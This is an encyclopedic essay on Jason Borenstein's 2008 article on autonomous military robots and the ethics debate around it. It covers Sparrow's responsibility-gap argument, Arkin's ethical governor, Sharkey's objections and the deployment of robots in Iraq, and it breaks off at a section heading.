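# Jason Borenstein's "The Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots" (2008) and the debate around it

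## The 2008 article and the weapons it was about

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The ethics of such weapons became a subject of its own in the 2000s, while the United States was sending thousands of robots to Iraq and Afghanistan. Almost all of those robots were unarmed, and people steered them. In 2008 Jason Borenstein, a philosopher at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), published *The Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* in the journal *Studies in Ethics, Law, and Technology* (volume 2, issue 1, pages 1–17). The article is about the ethics of letting armed robots make decisions that their operators had made until then.

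Two other positions shaped the debate at the time. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, had argued in *Killer robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime that such a weapon committed. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Borenstein's own university, was more hopeful. In a technical report, he set himself the goal of robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity", a phrase the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* in January 2008.

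"The Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots" is the earliest title about robots on Borenstein's curriculum vitae. The CV also lists a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Miami and, from July 2006, the directorship of Georgia Tech's graduate research ethics programs, which teach doctoral students how to conduct research responsibly. In many of his early papers he wrote about expert testimony, discussing whether laypeople can assess what experts claim and what courts should do with science. In 2008 he also published on privacy, on the boards that review research on human subjects, and on stickers about evolution in school textbooks. He presented the military robots article to the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics in Cincinnati on 7 March 2009, after it was published.

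In the abstract, Borenstein sets out to examine the ethical implications of creating and using "autonomous weapons systems". He observes that the US military had begun to build and deploy robotic weapons that human controllers might still be monitoring, and he predicts that "the next logical step" is to give the robots "incrementally more of the decision-making power". The abstract raises the ethical question but does not outline his argument or state his conclusion, so it leaves open whether he wanted a ban, restraint, conditions on use or simply more debate. It also does not give his views on responsibility or on distinguishing legitimate targets from others, and inferring them from Sparrow's or Arkin's views would be guesswork.

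The word "incrementally" still makes the forecast worth a closer look. If machines take over one function at a time, first steering, then the search for targets, then aiming, a government may never face a single decision to build an autonomous weapon, and critics would have no obvious moment to object. This follows from the premise, though Borenstein does not spell it out in the abstract, and it explains why someone might want to raise the ethical questions while people still controlled nearly everything.

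PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, lists only two works that cite the article: Patrick Lin's *Ethical Blowback from Emerging Technologies* (2010) and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Framing Robot Arms Control* (2013). The true number is probably higher, because a philosophy database can easily miss law reviews and engineering journals. The listing also doesn't show how either work used the article. Lin's subject, at least, is much wider than Borenstein's. In the advance text that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2010) posted, he asks how military technology rebounds on civilian life, and he covers drugs and devices that enhance soldiers as well as robots.

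In the same year, Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) published *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report much longer than Borenstein's article, which covered the laws of war, legal responsibility and the assessment of technological risk. Five years later, the field was still small enough that Altmann and Sparrow (2013), introducing a special issue on armed military robots, wrote of a need to raise awareness.

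### Military robots in 2007 and 2008

The force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had no robots on the ground. In *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, Peter W. Singer (2009) counted 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. Other counts are lower but still show very fast growth. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who became one of the leading critics of robot weapons, gives a range of 6,000 to 12,000 in *Killing Made Easy*. StrategyPage's *Armed Robots Roam Iraq* (2007) reports more than 5,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan combined in August 2007.

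The growth was mostly in bomb disposal. According to StrategyPage, all but a handful of the ground robots were unarmed. Soldiers drove them up to suspected roadside bombs, or sent them into caves and buildings where insurgents might be hiding. The first ground robot to kill anyone seems to have been an improvised weapon. Singer describes a unit that fixed anti-personnel mines to its MARCBOTs, $5,000 scouting robots that look like toy trucks, and sent them down alleys where it suspected an ambush. When the soldiers found an insurgent, they set off the mine, which also destroyed the robot.

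Armed robots were far more common in the air. According to Singer, the fleet of Predators, remotely flown aircraft that carry two Hellfire missiles, grew from fewer than 10 in 2001 to some 180 in 2007. By 2008 the US military owned 5,331 drones of all sizes, almost twice as many as its manned fighter planes, though most of the types he describes were for surveillance, not attack. The larger Reaper, which could carry up to fourteen Hellfires, joined the Predator in October 2007. Crews at an Air Force base in Nevada flew these aircraft over Afghanistan and Iraq, and a person decided whether to fire. But Sharkey notes that the operator's role was sometimes limited to deciding, in a very short time, whether to veto an attack.

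The Phalanx, a much more automatic weapon, was already in service at sea. It is a gun fixed to a ship's deck as a last defence against incoming missiles. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 article by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues including Arkin and Borenstein, cites the US Navy's description of the gun, which says it autonomously searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a target, then assesses whether the target has been destroyed. The article groups the Phalanx with Patriot anti-aircraft batteries and a sea mine that launches a torpedo at submarines by itself.

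SWORDS was the machine that came closest to the popular picture of a robot soldier. Foster-Miller built it from the Talon, a small tracked robot of the kind used against roadside bombs, by replacing the gripping arm with a gun mount. An operator watched through the robot's cameras and aimed and fired the gun over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable. In January 2005, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* that the Army would send 18 SWORDS robots to Iraq that spring, but only three arrived, in June 2007.

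Accounts differ on what the three robots did in Iraq. Singer wrote in early 2009 that SWORDS had served in street patrols, reconnaissance and sniping, and had guarded checkpoints and observation posts. Sharkey concluded that, as far as anyone could tell, the Army never used the robots in action. He relays two explanations. One is a joke among US special forces, who called the machine the "Taliban Re-supply Vehicle" because a fighter could tip it over and take the gun. The other comes from Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems. According to National Defense, which printed a fuller version, Fahey told a robotics conference that the turret had moved without a command. He said the gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it".

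The manufacturer called the withdrawal "an urban legend" and said the robots were still in the field, according to Gizmodo. Marchant and colleagues agree, based on the company's own website, that the three robots had served in Iraq for over a year and were still there in April 2008, contrary to "unfounded rumors".

These accounts conflict less than they appear to, since a robot can spend a year in Iraq without fighting. One man complained to National Defense about a mobile weapon "that can't be mobile" and asked why the Army did not just put the gun on a tripod, which suggests that the robots stayed in one place. Singer's list of patrols and sniping is harder to reconcile with the other accounts, and he names no source for it. Fahey's version deserves more weight than the company's, because he was responsible for the programme and had no product to sell.

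### Remote control, automatic defence and autonomy

Writers used the word "autonomous" differently, so they disagreed about whether any of these machines already qualified. Sparrow counted cruise missiles, torpedoes and drones among the "autonomous weapon systems" that armed forces were using. Lin denied that SWORDS was even a robot, because it did nothing without its operator. Much of the confusion goes away if one asks only who decides on the attack, which is usually described in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can only supervise and stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person has any part in the attack once the weapon is running.

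SWORDS and the Predator were remote-controlled weapons with a human in the loop. A drone can be highly autonomous in flight while people still make every decision to use lethal force. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, took off at the click of a mouse, flew its mission by satellite navigation and landed on command, but it carried cameras and radar, not missiles.

In its fully automatic mode, the Phalanx picks out a target and shoots at it with no further human decision, so it is an autonomous weapon system under the definition given at the outset. Few people found it troubling, because it fires from a fixed mount at missiles that are about to hit the ship, after a crew has chosen to switch it on. It does not have to tell combatants from civilians. The moral questions become much harder when the targets are people on land, and by 2010 that prospect was less remote. Lin mentions sentry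 robots on the borders of Israel and South Korea that challenged trespassers and could shoot those who failed to identify themselves.

Aegis, the system that controls weapons fire on US Navy ships, illustrates an incremental transfer of control. Marchant and colleagues, drawing on Singer's work, describe its four settings. In "semiautomatic", people keep the firing decision. In "automatic special", they set the priorities and the computer works out how to carry them out. In "automatic", people watch, but the system runs without their input. In "casualty", it takes whatever measures its program selects to save the ship. The crew can move between these arrangements by changing a setting, without changing the hardware.

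There were practical reasons to see the further transfer as the "next logical step". Commanders wanted one soldier to direct many robots, but Sharkey points out that one soldier cannot operate several by remote control. Radio links also fail, and Marchant and colleagues add that humans make decisions more slowly than the machines operate. In a 2009 plan, the US Air Force expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", with software that could make combat decisions within legal limits.

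Other evidence that people cite for the trend is weaker. Congress had demanded that a third of deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015, but a person may still drive an unmanned vehicle remotely. The SWORDS affair is evidence against the trend. If Fahey was right, a turret that moved without a command was enough to make the Army distrust a weapon that could not choose targets at all. Borenstein's forecast was reasonable as a statement of direction, but much less so as a claim that engineering alone would bring the change about. The direction has held. *Warfare* (2026) describes automated weapons on the battlefield, with many countries in favour of a ban and enough holdouts to prevent one.

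### The rules such a weapon would have to meet

Everyone in the debate judges these weapons by the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law. These international rules on how armed force may be used rest largely on the Geneva and Hague conventions and their later protocols. Two duties matter most here.

Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, is the duty to attack only legitimate targets. It protects civilians and, as Sharkey explains, soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. A soldier can therefore be a lawful target one moment and protected a few seconds later, when he drops his rifle and raises his hands. A uniform alone does not show whether someone is a lawful target, and insurgents may not wear one.

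Even when a target is legitimate, the duty of proportionality forbids causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage expected from the attack. The rule permits some civilian deaths. An attack on a warship may be lawful even if chaplains and medical staff on board, who are not combatants, will probably die with the crew. The rule requires a judgement that weighs two unlike things, lives and military advantage, before anyone knows how the attack will turn out.

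Soldiers get both judgements wrong, sometimes through malice and often through haste or fear. When they do, a person can be held legally responsible, and a war crimes tribunal can try that person for a serious violation.

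## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully

A tribunal that tries a soldier for a war crime assumes that a person decided to commit it. If a machine makes the decision, there may be no one to try. Sparrow based his case against autonomous weapons on that possibility. He put the question of responsibility before all others about these weapons because, if no one could justly be held responsible for what they did, using them would be wrong and the other questions would not need answers.

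### Sparrow's argument

His argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Armed forces may use a weapon only if someone can normally bear moral and legal responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime, its programmers do not fairly bear that responsibility.
3. The officer who sent the weapon into action does not fairly bear it either.
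4. The machine cannot bear it.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow does not argue that his three candidates are the only ones, though the conclusion depends on it.

Sparrow asks the reader to imagine an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signaled that they want to surrender. He stipulates that the aircraft has not mistaken its target or misread its orders, and that it has full information about what will follow. It also has reasons for the bombing. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war crimes charge.

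Sparrow thinks someone has to answer for such deaths, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin". He also thinks the army owes their relatives an explanation of who killed them and why. And courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the people behind them, which would have disastrous effects on how armies fight. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for that reason.

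Sparrow agrees that the programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also come to act in ways its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

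Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target and is responsible for any resulting deaths. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning may apply to an autonomous weapon that is merely unpredictable. He argues that it fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions but do not determine them.

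The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but holding it responsible would make sense only if people could punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering. An army could damage or destroy a robot, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling, so that they would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Sending it to die would be as bad as sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

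Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but who understand too little to answer for them. He expects this to be true of robots for the foreseeable future. Later writers call the result a responsibility gap, in which a machine does serious wrong and no one can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias had already used the term in 2004 for machines that learn.

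Sparrow's conclusion is milder than his premises alone suggest. An army could decree that the commanding officer is always held responsible for the weapon. The victims would then have someone to blame, but the officer might go to prison for something he could not control. Sparrow concludes that using the weapon is unfair either to the people it may kill or to the officer.

### The South African gun and the question of choice

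In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded fourteen. Marchant and colleagues call the gun "semi-autonomous" and the deaths accidental. They use the case to illustrate how hard it is to predict the dangers of robots, but do not discuss what went wrong.

The cause was probably a familiar one. If a part was defective, the manufacturer or the maintenance crew may be to blame. If the software was faulty, the programmers may be, and if someone mishandled the gun, that person or whoever trained him may be. If everyone took proper care and the gun failed anyway, the deaths were the kind of accident that armies had long before robots, which Sparrow's first premise allows for. Investigators might never find out which of these happened, but lacking evidence is a different problem from having no one to blame. None of these explanations involves the gun deciding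 to kill anyone, so the accident is a poor example of Sparrow's gap.

Sparrow's responsibility gap therefore seems to arise only when a machine makes its own choice, which limits the argument's reach. Sparrow himself says that weapons that only steer themselves or pursue a target raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. Even the Phalanx, an automatic ship's gun, has nothing like the aircraft's reasons for bombing prisoners.

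In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) conjecture that a machine that cannot revise the ends its programmers gave it can malfunction, but lacks the kind of autonomy that creates Sparrow's responsibility gap. This raises a problem for the example of the surrendering soldiers. Sparrow explains in a footnote that the aircraft's "reasons" might come from a calculation that weighs objectives its makers programmed, such as preserving friendly forces and attacking enemy morale. In that case people chose the ends and failed to rule out killing prisoners as a means, so making the aircraft more realistic makes the massacre look more like negligent programming. Marchant and colleagues, who stay neutral on Sparrow's argument, write that a civilian programmer whose code does not recognise a white flag might be legally liable.

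Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon can learn. After months on patrol, a weapon might learn to treat any group walking towards it as an attack, and fire on soldiers who are coming to surrender. The weapon has no aims of its own, but no part broke and nobody wrote the rule it followed. Marchant and colleagues note that if makers could predict what a robot would learn, they could program the behaviour instead. They add that even without learning, large teams write programs with millions of lines of code that no single member knows in full.

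Sparrow says that a weapon's unpredictability is enough by itself to raise difficult ethical questions, but also that an officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon may be in the same position as one who orders artillery fire. The comparison with artillery seems the better guide, because an officer who uses a weapon that he knows may have learned something dangerous is knowingly risking other people's lives.

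### Whether people remain responsible

Most of Sparrow's critics argue that people remain responsible even if a machine does reach the middle ground. Simpson and Müller use his own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. They accept that responsibility gaps exist. In 1993, for example, two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, no one was fully responsible for his death. But when the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda abducted and armed children, its leader Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants were plainly responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone not competent to use it is negligent, even if that person is nearly competent. Simpson and Müller think the same is true of sending a nearly autonomous robot to war.

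This is a strong reply because it shows that a commander can be to blame without controlling each killing. It works less well for a robot that has passed years of demanding tests. Kony knew what armed children were likely to do, and wanted them to do it. An officer who had every reason to trust a robot, and was surprised by its first atrocity, would be more like the parents of the two boys.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that the commander keeps control because he switches the weapon on. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car around it instead of stopping. In his view the robots decided nothing and were only carrying out a program that someone had started. He adds that children eventually leave their parents' care, but an AI system always needs a person to activate it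 and give it a task. Sparrow's commander therefore had a choice, he concludes, and could foresee that a weapon acting by itself might make errors.

Sparrow never denied that officers choose whether to deploy a weapon, but he doubted that this choice makes them responsible for the particular massacre that follows. Calderonio claims that human control persists after activation, but the robots in his factory cannot stop until they have finished the car or failed to. The person at the button controls whether the process begins, but not what the robots do afterwards. Someone who starts a dangerous machine may be reckless, but that is a different wrong from deliberately bombing prisoners. Calderonio concedes that putting all the blame for the redesigned car on the person at the button "may be too much", and that his argument may narrow the responsibility gap without entirely closing it.

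If the commander should not carry all the blame, perhaps others should share it. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that Sparrow's problem can be solved within the military chain of command by dividing responsibility between the weapon's creators and the civilian and military superiors who put it to use. Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, describes a longer chain of responsibility that begins with the voters who elect a government. He adds that one person's responsibility need not reduce another's, so a superior can remain fully responsible for an order even if the soldier who obeys it is responsible too.

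Hellström also thinks that a robot that learns from praise and blame might one day bear some of the responsibility itself. People may be more willing to accept this than philosophers are. He cites a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for wrong decisions, such as giving patients too much radiation. He points out that people's tendency to blame machines does not justify blaming them, and many researchers fear that people will use robots to escape blame.

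Sharing responsibility among the programmers, testers and officers doesn't help if they all took proper care, because there is no blame to divide. The law has a similar difficulty. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) explains that commanders are responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them, and argues that autonomous weapons obscure this duty by dividing up the decision. According to Human Rights Watch (2015), commanders and operators would be directly responsible only in the rare cases where they had specifically intended to commit crimes by misusing the weapon.

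The legal gap is wider than the moral one because a reckless officer deserves blame even if he intended no crime. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI changes the moral position little. Armies have been putting more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it since the first long-range artillery, and on this view AI only speeds that up.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013) agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer. This person would sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do, even with no other causal link to their actions. This largely removes the unfairness to the officer, who would know what he had agreed to. It does less for the relatives of the dead. Sparrow thought they should learn who was responsible and what that person's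 reasons were, but a volunteer would have no reasons to give them.

### Whether every death needs a culprit

Critics can also reject Sparrow's first premise. Hellström suggests that a society could accept deaths caused by robots as a calculated risk, as it does with traffic deaths. When people die on the roads, hardly anyone is held responsible for setting the speed limit too high.

Simpson and Müller develop a similar idea through the example of a bridge. Engineers must build it to withstand certain loads and weather, officials must inspect it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is responsible. But if the cause was a once-in-300-years flood, there may be no one to blame, because a stronger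 bridge would have taken resources that others needed more.

They apply the same scheme to robots. Governments would set the required reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapons only within set limits. The standard might, for example, allow a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If everyone did their duty and a robot still killed a civilian, the death would be tragic but nobody's fault.

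This looks unfair to the civilians, who never agreed to the risk, while the army that sends the robots keeps its own soldiers safe. Simpson and Müller answer with some arithmetic, partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman. Imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that about 40 of them will die. Three policies could reduce the toll:

| Policy | Expected deaths |
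|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 20 |
| Cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for 10 million people and halve it for the other 10 million | 10 |

The second policy saves more lives than the first, but it does so by making a million people five times as likely to die. The third is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that robots can be like the third policy. One side's soldiers escape the danger altogether, and the other side's civilians are safer than they would be against an all-human force. The civilians' risk of unjust death from a force with robots (*r*₂) must be lower than their risk from an all-human force (*r*₁), and as low as the technology allows.

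Sparrow could reply that telling a family that a death fell within the permitted error rate does not show the respect he was asking for. Simpson and Müller answer that convention partly decides what counts as disrespect. They argue that soldiers have grown used to artillery and that people will grow used to robots. The comparison is unconvincing because an officer is responsible for where the shells land, and whether anyone would be responsible for what the robot does is the question in dispute.

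Simpson and Müller's comparison of risks also assumes that the war happens either way. If governments go to war more readily when robots do the fighting, civilians could be in more danger overall even though each attack is more careful. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious but leave it open, along with the question of whether *r*₂ would be lower than *r*₁. Arkin expects that it would be, and Sharkey expects the opposite.

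## Whether a robot can tell legitimate targets from others

Arkin is optimistic about robots largely because of how badly soldiers behave. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article based mainly on his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he writes that he does not expect robots to be perfectly ethical in battle but is "convinced" that they can do better than human soldiers. He was more cautious in November 2008, when he told the New York Times that this was his "research hypothesis".

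### Arkin's case and the Iraq survey

A soldier who glimpses someone in a dark doorway may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot is expendable, so it can hold its fire until its sensors give a clearer picture. This is probably Arkin's best argument, because it does not require the robot to be smarter than the soldier.

Arkin adds that robots need not have emotions such as fear and anger, which lead soldiers to commit crimes. They also need not share the human habit of ignoring information that does not fit their expectations, which he thinks helps explain why the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could combine data from more sources than a person can, including radar that works through walls and sensors that detect sound or ground vibration. A robot on patrol with soldiers could also report their misconduct, which might discourage it.

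Marchant and colleagues repeat these reasons almost word for word. They also report Sharkey's doubts without taking sides, so the article does not show which view Borenstein, one of its co-authors, held.

Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from an Army survey. According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, a team of Army experts questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in the late summer and autumn of 2006. It was the first of the Army's mental health surveys in Iraq to cover ethics. About 10% of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking them or damaging their property when it was not necessary. Arkin also lists what they said about their attitudes and experience:

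| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

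Well over a third of the troops would allow torture in some circumstances, and 17% thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* replied that the troops who had such thoughts "did not act on them". That is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted mistreating noncombatants, unless those troops were not the ones who had such thoughts.

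The survey shows that soldiers' conduct could be much better, but it did not measure how often they attack the wrong person. The team asked about mistreatment such as kicking noncombatants and damaging their property, and found that troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do it. A robot would not kick anyone out of anger, but it might mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle. An army that replaced its angriest soldiers with robots could therefore have fewer beatings but more mistaken killings.

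Human troops' conduct could also improve. The survey team recommended better training in battlefield ethics, which the Army and the Marine Corps were already developing.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin wants to make robots obey the laws of war with software he calls an ethical governor, which blocks a robot's lethal action if it breaks coded rules. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and it works in five steps:

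1. The robot's recognition software assigns each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a degree of certainty *λ*. People set a threshold *τ* before the mission. If *λ* is below *τ*, the robot may not attack, though it can try to get a better view.
2. The governor turns the sensor data and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
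3. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and apply on every mission, while others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. If the attack would break even one of them, the governor blocks it.
4. It looks for a rule that requires the attack. If there is none, the robot does not fire, even though nothing forbids it to.
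5. It estimates the harm from different weapons and release points, and compares this with a limit that depends on the target's military importance on a scale of 1 to 5. At level 1 the prototype allowed no collateral damage at all, and at level 5 it allowed even "high" damage.

When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which rule prevented it, so that the robot or a human commander can make a new plan. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the program has the robot treat him as a noncombatant and call friendly forces to take him prisoner.

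Arkin's laboratory tested the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers attend a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack.

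The outcome of the taxi scenario depends heavily on choices people make in advance. The drone also carried Hellfire missiles. In the prototype's invented figures, these had a far smaller blast than the bomb but were only 20% effective against a small convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. The software starts with the most effective weapon and tries less effective ones only if it cannot find an acceptable way to use the first. Because the limit for this convoy allowed some collateral damage, the software did not need to check whether a missile would spare the taxi.

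Both scenarios begin after the drone has confidently identified the enemy, so they show that software can apply rules once it has the facts, but not that a drone could establish those facts in a war. Arkin acknowledges that this ability is a major assumption of his research. In the conclusion of his 2007 report, which Schneier reproduced, he listed four "daunting problems", which did not include recognising targets. In the later article he added a fifth, developing software with "superior target discrimination capabilities".

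The certainty threshold only helps if the software estimates its own certainty accurately. If it reports 99% certainty but is right in only 70% of such cases, even a strict threshold will allow many mistaken attacks. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also argues that the main difficulty with the governor is classifying people correctly. For example, the law allows attacks on civilians who take part in the fighting, so the governor must distinguish them from other civilians. Even so, the article grants that robots might one day be statistically "better" soldiers.

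### Recognising objects and understanding people

In *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, Sharkey (2008) wrote that "no computational system can discriminate between combatants and innocents in a close-contact encounter". He was describing the technology of December 2008, and he added that no system could "yet" deal with the huge number of circumstances in which lethal force is inappropriate. Another reason he gave was that programs need a clear definition of a noncombatant, but the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions says only that a civilian is someone who is not a combatant. He also wrote that sensors were not good enough, particularly for fighting insurgents in cities, a point he repeated in Sharkey (2009).

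The point about definitions has held up least well, because programs now learn to recognise categories from labelled examples, without a written definition. But someone still has to label the examples, and a photograph of a man with a rifle may not show whether he is an insurgent or a shepherd guarding his flock.

Sensors and software have improved a great deal since 2008, and according to *Warfare*, automated weapons are "increasingly capable of replacing human soldiers". But a weapon can replace a soldier without being any better at sparing civilians. Judging that would require knowing how many of the people it attacked were civilians, and how many civilians it encountered but did not attack.

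In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) writes that a weapon hunting armed men in a place like Afghanistan would have to distinguish an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella while moving, in all kinds of light and from many angles. It would also have to notice and count unarmed people nearby, including children, to judge whether an attack was proportionate.

He accepts that better computer vision may make these problems manageable. He worries more about cases in which the machine correctly identifies what it sees but misjudges whether it is a legitimate target. For example, in many places men carry guns as a matter of honour, and a tank may be standing in a playground for children to climb on.

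Marchant and colleagues retell an example of the difficulty from Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*. A bartender tries to scare away a customer's hiccups by pretending to threaten him with a gun. A robot sentry mistakes the gesture for an attack and shoots the bartender.

A better camera might help a robot distinguish a pointed finger from a pistol. But if the bartender had used a real, unloaded pistol, the robot could correctly identify the weapon, the man holding it and the man it was pointed at, and still kill someone who was trying to help a customer. Understanding the scene would require knowing that people try to cure hiccups with a fright, and connecting that with what had happened in the bar a minute earlier.

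Arkin could reply that a robot with no fear for itself can wait to see whether the bartender shoots. That works if the robot is the only one in danger, but a sentry protects other people, and if the threat is real, the customer may die while the robot waits. So Arkin's best argument is weaker whenever a robot is guarding someone, because the robot then has a reason to shoot early, as a frightened soldier does.

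A robot would also need to recognise when soldiers are surrendering. Marchant and colleagues report that during the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers raised makeshift white flags to an unarmed drone that was checking the results of a battleship's shelling. A program might learn to recognise white flags, and Sparrow considers a convention under which soldiers would carry electronic "surrender beacons". But neither would protect an unconscious soldier, who may look exactly like one lying in ambush.

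Proportionality requires still more knowledge of the situation. According to Sparrow, the number of civilian deaths that are permissible in an attack depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether there is another way to achieve it and whether the chance will come again. He finds it hard to imagine a computer judging this without human-level general intelligence. The ethical governor avoids the problem by having people rate the target's importance beforehand, but a bridge rated important in the morning may have no military value by the afternoon if the enemy has already crossed it.

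Arkin has also suggested letting a human operator monitor the robot's ethical reasoning and step in. Others would have the robot ask for instructions in cases it cannot resolve. Sparrow answers that a machine too unreliable to make ethical judgements is also too unreliable to recognise when it needs help. That goes a little too far, since people often recognise that a question is hard without being able to answer it, and software might do the same. But Sparrow's objection holds in the bartender case, because a robot that classified an event as an attack with high confidence would have no reason to ask for instructions.

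### Perfection or the average soldier

Arkin can accept that robots will make such mistakes and still recommend using robots, because soldiers make mistakes too. He would count it as success if robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do in the same situations. Sparrow thinks this may be entirely the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by pointing out that others usually kill three. Sparrow suggests that the standard is arguably perfection when innocent lives are at stake.

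It is reasonable to demand perfection when it comes to deliberate killing, but less reasonable for honest mistakes, since a careful soldier may shoot a civilian at night without being negligent. Sparrow objects that whoever sends a robot into battle expecting it to break the rules now and then has accepted those violations in advance. But a general who has read the Army's survey also knows that some of his soldiers will mistreat civilians. Sparrow replies that people can obey the rules, so it is fair to demand that they always do. This is a good reason to blame a soldier who breaks them, but it gives a villager little reason to prefer soldiers if they are more likely than the robots to kill him.

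Some supporters of robotic weapons appeal to what the villagers at risk would choose. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams, who argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's far more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that such consent is close to coerced, because the only alternative is a worse danger. He seems right that this preference does not give anyone permission to attack, but it still suggests that the people at risk care how many people are harmed.

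Both standards are difficult to test. No series of trials can prove that a robot will never make a mistake. Showing that it is better than the average soldier requires an error rate for soldiers, which the Iraq survey does not provide. Suppose armies agreed that soldiers wrongly shoot one in every 1,000 civilians they meet at checkpoints. Testers would then need about 3,000 encounters between the robot and civilians, without a single wrongful shooting, to be 95% confident that it did better. They would also have to check that the robot still stopped attackers, since one that never fires would pass the first test.

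An army could stage that many encounters, but making them resemble a war would be much harder. A real enemy would look for ways to fool the robot, perhaps by disguising fighters as something it had learned to ignore, and a robot that had passed every trial might then start to fail.

Sharkey feared that armies would not wait for the evidence. In a winter 2008 article, available from Scientists for Global Responsibility (2019), he warned that people might use the promise that robots could soon discriminate to argue for going ahead at once, "regardless of collateral casualties". Arkin's 2007 report gives little support for such haste, since he wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether his project would succeed.

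### Where discrimination is easier

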